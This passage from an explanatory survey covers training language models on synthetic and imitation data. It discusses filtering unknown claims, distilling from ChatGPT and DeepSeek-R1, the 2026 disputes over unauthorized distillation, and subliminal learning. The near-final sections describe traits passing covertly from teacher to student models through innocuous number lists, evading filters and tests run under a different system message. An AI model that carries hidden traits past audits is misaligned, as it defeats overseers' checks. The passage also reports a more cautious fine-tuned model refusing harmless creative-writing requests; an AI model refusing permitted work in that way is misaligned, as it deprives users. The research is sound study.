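3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it, and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

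Qwen3-4B's base model met this standard of knowledge for 79.4% of the factual claims. The team fine-tuned it on the original responses, on the rewritten ones, and on a version with the base model's own answers to factual questions. They then prompted the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training responses | Claims that were correct | Number of correct claims | Refusals |
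|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Base model's own | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Rewritten to contain only known claims | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training on the model's own answers, as Self-Instruct does, did not help. A base model can invent facts in its own responses too, and training on them rewards the same guessing. Removing claims the model did not know helped a lot, but mainly by making the model more cautious. It refused about half of the biography requests and gave only half as many correct facts in total.

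To isolate the cause, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims among the factual claims they kept. They did not change the requests or the number of refusals in the training data.

| Known claims in the training data | Correct claims in biographies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Unknown facts in the training answers clearly matter, but it makes a negligible difference whether half or none of the facts are known. One possible reason is that all three models saw 302 refusals, but only the model trained on known facts alone could learn from them to consistently answer what it knew and decline the rest. Once the answers also contain unknown facts, a lack of knowledge no longer predicts a refusal. The sets differed somewhat in the number of claims per response, which the team could not keep equal.

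In a test with invented concepts inserted into ordinary questions, the model trained on rewritten responses declined 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% after normal SFT. But the extra caution also led it to wrongly decline more of the answerable ones. Its average on programming, mathematics and other general tests was 0.9 points lower, partly because it refused some harmless creative-writing requests.

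The same dataset can be safe for one base model and harmful for another, because the right training data depends on what a model already knows. FLAN includes factual questions whose answers were not chosen to match the base model's knowledge, and answers generated by a stronger model can likewise go beyond what a weaker student knows. Checking every claim against each new base model takes many model calls, and Becker and colleagues consider their current method too computationally demanding for large datasets.

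## What a model gains by imitating a stronger one

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or skill. Early in 2023, several groups had fine-tuned models this way and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT itself. The developers of Vicuna, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Had such claims been right, anyone could have copied a commercial model cheaply by collecting its answers.

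They list Self-Instruct as an imitation method alongside Alpaca, although in its original experiment GPT-3 learned from its own text.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues trained the base models GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU similarity of 8% between a request and its closest neighbor, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions.

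About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. These ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but kept improving with a larger base model.

The results were very different on three tests with fixed answers: MMLU, the HumanEval programming test, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on the broad ChatGPT data did not raise accuracy on any of them, and sometimes lowered it, no matter how much data the team added.

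To see what the students had learned, the team compared their answers with ChatGPT's. The last column compares two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
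| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the student was almost as similar to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, both models wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge only the writing, which was much the same in both answers.

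The choice of requests may also have raised the students' ratings. The team left out programming questions because crowd workers could not check them reliably, so the ratings did not cover a field where the students were weak. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so using it as the judge did not solve the problem.

The finding that imitation doesn't improve benchmark scores doesn't always hold. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT in 2023, its scores on MMLU and grade-school math both rose. The MMLU gain may be partly due to prompt format, because their prompts contained no solved examples and those of Gudibande and colleagues contained five. Format is a weaker explanation for the math gain, because the math prompts included eight worked solutions. Imitation could therefore improve some skills, though the student remained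 far behind its teacher.

The student models also imitated ChatGPT's caution. On a test designed to provoke offensive text, their answers became less toxic as they were trained on more imitation data. A developer who already has a strong base model can imitate an assistant's manner instead of paying people to write many of the training examples.

### Six thousand questions on one task

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single task. They took ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them and had it write similar ones. Self-Instruct uses its seeds in much the same way, but here a stronger model wrote the new examples. ChatGPT produced 6,000 pairs, with answers of only a few words.

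| Model | Untuned | Broad ChatGPT data | 6,000 narrow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

The narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while the broad data widened it. The paper concludes that copying one ability is far more feasible than copying a whole model.

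LLaMA probably did not learn many of the tested facts from the 6,000 pairs, since most of the test questions were presumably about other things. More likely, it learned to answer this kind of question with a short name or date. The score counts only answers that match the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to answer in friendly full sentences may lose points for correct answers. Solved examples in the test prompts would reduce this effect, but the paper describes the test as three-shot in one place and zero-shot in another.

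Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning mainly as a way to get a model to use what it learned in pretraining, a view close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, the narrow data did more to make LLaMA's own knowledge easier to access than to transfer ChatGPT's. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous amount of imitation data or a better base model.

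### Learning from written-out reasoning

Imitation looked more promising once teachers began to write out long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to do this mostly through reinforcement learning. The first version, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's base model with no supervised fine-tuning. For each question it wrote 16 responses, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer and the required format. During training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

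DeepSeek developed R1 from this work and then fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on its output. The fine-tuned models did better than the original developers' own instruction-tuned versions. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 70-billion-parameter Llama beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, on mathematics and programming.

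DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher, by applying the same kind of reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The distilled model did better. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) made a similar comparison on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, using only R1's responses to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 for distillation. It found that fine-tuning on such a small set can beat reinforcement learning on the same base model, which usually takes far more data and computation.

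One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. R1-Zero's training method, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that response. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. If four of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing about the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets all 16 wrong about 85% of the time. Imitating a teacher gives it a correct solution to learn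 from at the start.

This comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. The result shows that imitating an existing teacher is a cheaper way to train a small model, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

Public collections of reasoning have since become very large. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, cites datasets of reasoning examples from the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, each with a million examples according to its name. Developers also reuse the questions and replace the answers. For example, *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes sampling 80,000 programming questions, 37,000 of them unique, from the open OpenThoughts and NVIDIA Nemotron datasets, discarding the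 original responses, and generating new ones suited to the student model.

A student model doesn't always need this much data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues got better results from many passes over 400 reasoning examples than from one pass over 51,200.

### Why imitation works better than it did in 2023

Student models are now much stronger before imitation begins. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 14.5% on grade-school math. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7% in a similar test by An and colleagues. A student that can already produce most of a solution has less to learn from each example. Gudibande and colleagues also found that using a better base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data.

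The training text also contains the steps. Take an invented example, with made-up probabilities for what an untuned student would write:

| Training response to "What is 17 × 24?" | Student's probability for each result |
|---|---|
| 408 | 0.05 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68. The total is 408. | 0.90 for 340, 0.95 for 68, 0.90 for 408 |

The student mostly learns one fact about 17 and 24 from the short response. The longer one shows a method that works for other numbers, using steps the student can nearly always carry out. Once the student has learned to write out these steps, it gets all three results right about 77% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often included explanations, but seldom the attempts, doubts and checks that lead to a solution.

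Answers to mathematics and programming problems are also easier to check, because a program can compare a final number with the reference or run a piece of code. Nobody had verified the answers in the ShareGPT conversations. Checking helps but isn't essential. In the Countdown experiments by Chandra and colleagues, solutions with wrong final answers still gave about half the gain of correct ones.

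Finally, modern training sets contain more data for each skill. In experiments by Kim, Luo and colleagues, a reasoning model's unaided solution to a mathematics problem took about 12,000 tokens, roughly 34 times the average ShareGPT response. At that length, answers to 920 problems would total about 11 million tokens for competition mathematics alone. The 2023 students had at most 150 million tokens for everything from jokes to programming. Modern training sets are also larger overall. Jais 3's SFT run used 40.8 billion tokens of all kinds, 272 times the 2023 maximum.

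No experiment has separated these four changes, but some evidence suggests that the teacher's superior ability accounts for only part of the gain. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a student improved considerably after training only on wrong solutions from a smaller model. The student is unlikely to have gained greater skill from that teacher. The solutions gave it examples of reasoning at length, and it apparently improved by reasoning that way with abilities it already had.

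Gudibande and colleagues were therefore right about the students and data they tested, but their title was too pessimistic about later work. They had said that better base models and much more data could close the gap, and developers later got both. Reasoning distillation also resembles their successful narrow experiment more than their broad one, because it focuses training on a few skills and tests the student on them.

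### The 2026 dispute over distillation

As imitation became more useful, American companies began to accuse Chinese ones of doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

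| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive requests |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic described distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to competitors using it without permission. OpenAI and Google had also published statements on distillation, which Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

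Anthropic also warned that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This can be true even though the 2023 study found that students became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT. Ordinary conversations contain many examples of caution for a student to copy, while training data limited to programming and tool use may contain hardly any.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of intellectual property theft over its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the distillation claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

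On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

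The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 can't be right as written. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry called distillation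 common practice, said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

The claim about American use of Chinese models is correct in at least one case, since the Allen Institute for AI openly used DeepSeek R1 to write training answers for Olmo 3. However, anyone can download R1, whereas the American companies object to access they had not allowed. The dispute continued on September 30, when OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

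DeepSeek had addressed part of the question a year before the 2026 accusations, in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It said that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have passed on knowledge indirectly. It also said that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining, but this statement does not cover later fine-tuning.

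### What the volume of data can't show

None of these figures measures how much ability the Chinese models gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, enough to make up a large part of a modern SFT dataset. But a company may discard many answers, use some only for testing, or have the other model grade answers instead of writing them. Even the amount used in training is a poor guide to the gain. Training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text in 2023 produced no gain on the three benchmarks Gudibande and colleagues used, while 920 answers from R1 were enough to improve a stronger base model's reasoning.

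A direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. None of the accused companies has published such a test. Interconnects discussed the question in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* after Anthropic's announcement. Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

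Similarities between a student model's writing and its teacher's can help identify the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their teacher's characteristic sentence patterns, even after the researchers remove formatting that would reveal the teacher. But students copy style most easily, so a similar style doesn't show that a student also gained its teacher's abilities. Chatbot text on the web could also make models resemble each other without deliberate copying.

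A model that begins by imitating another doesn't have to remain behind it, because its developer can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from checked answers instead of a teacher. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 came from this kind of training. Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for pure imitation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion, saying that Chinese developers distill American models and "can never get ahead of us".

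### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up something from its teacher that nobody would find by reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers tell the teacher in a system message that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
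3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the same base model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the message about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

After training, the student names cats more often, although its training data never mentions animals. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and weaker effects in an open Qwen model.

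The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. As a simplified example, suppose the message about cats strengthens a signal inside the teacher that also makes the digit 7 slightly more likely. The lists then contain a few extra 7s. A student with the same base has the same signal, so training it to produce the extra 7s can strengthen that signal and make "cat" more likely too. In a model with a different base, 7 may have no connection with cats.

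*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) studies this condition in a very small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three meaningless ones. The teacher learns to recognize digits. The student trains only on the teacher's three meaningless outputs for images of random noise, and the researchers then test it on real digits. The two networks start with identical parameters, the only connection between their training procedures. The paper attributes the student's success at recognizing digits to this shared start, which lets the same adjustments have the same meaning in both networks.

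### How reliable the effect is

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in larger models. They fine-tuned most of their students with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$W_0$ is one of the model's original tables of parameters, $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ is the width of the thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536.

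The trait transferred best at middle ranks. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never appeared. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and it also depended on the system message. The table shows how often Qwen students mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Each row uses the rank that gave the strongest effect when the training and test system messages matched.

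| System message in training | Tested with Qwen's message | Tested with no message | Tested with ChatGPT's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The same student could mention wolves in nearly every answer or almost never, depending on one line of the prompt. A safety test that uses a different message from the one in training could therefore miss the trait. Nief and colleagues also saw the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They could not explain the stronger results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

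Experiments from November 2026 show that the effect can nevertheless go beyond a favorite word. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models that can process images were trained only on a teacher's numbers. This shifted how they processed unrelated images toward the teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls or the color teal. The shift was between an eighth and a half as large as the teacher's. All 18 students from a second model family also shifted, by an average of 2.92%.

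Some kinds of hidden transfer may not require a shared base model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a trait that passed from a Pythia model to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which is a different size and was trained separately on different data. The two models share only a tokenizer. The trait passes through tokens that both models represent as similar to it, so the mechanism differs from the one Cloud and colleagues found.

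### Filtering self-generated data

Self-generated data meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because the model that writes the data and the student share a base model. The concern arises when the writer differs from the student in some unwanted way, perhaps because of its system message or earlier fine-tuning. This wasn't the case in Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 had no special trait to pass on to itself. Several methods deliberately use a writer that differs from the student. Self-Align gives the writer 16 principles that the student isn't given, and Magpie trains a base model on text from its own tuned version.

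Ordinary filters offer little protection, because a number list can have the right format, resemble no other example and contain no false statement, yet still carry the trait. Removing the visible differences is not reliable either. In one test, *The Balloon Effect* (2026) fixed nearly all the numbers in advance, so the teachers could vary only things like spacing and list length. Two teachers with different traits then wrote identical responses in 92% to 93% of cases, but their students still differed. For one pair of traits, the difference consistently went in the opposite direction from usual, so the students were not simply copying the teachers' preferences.

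A developer therefore has to examine the models as well as the data. The developer can test the writer for unwanted behavior before generating any data, and after training can compare the student, under the product's system messages, with one trained on the same kind of data from an unmodified writer. Using a writer with a different base model from the student's should reduce the risk of ordinary subliminal learning, but the data would then no longer be self-generated.
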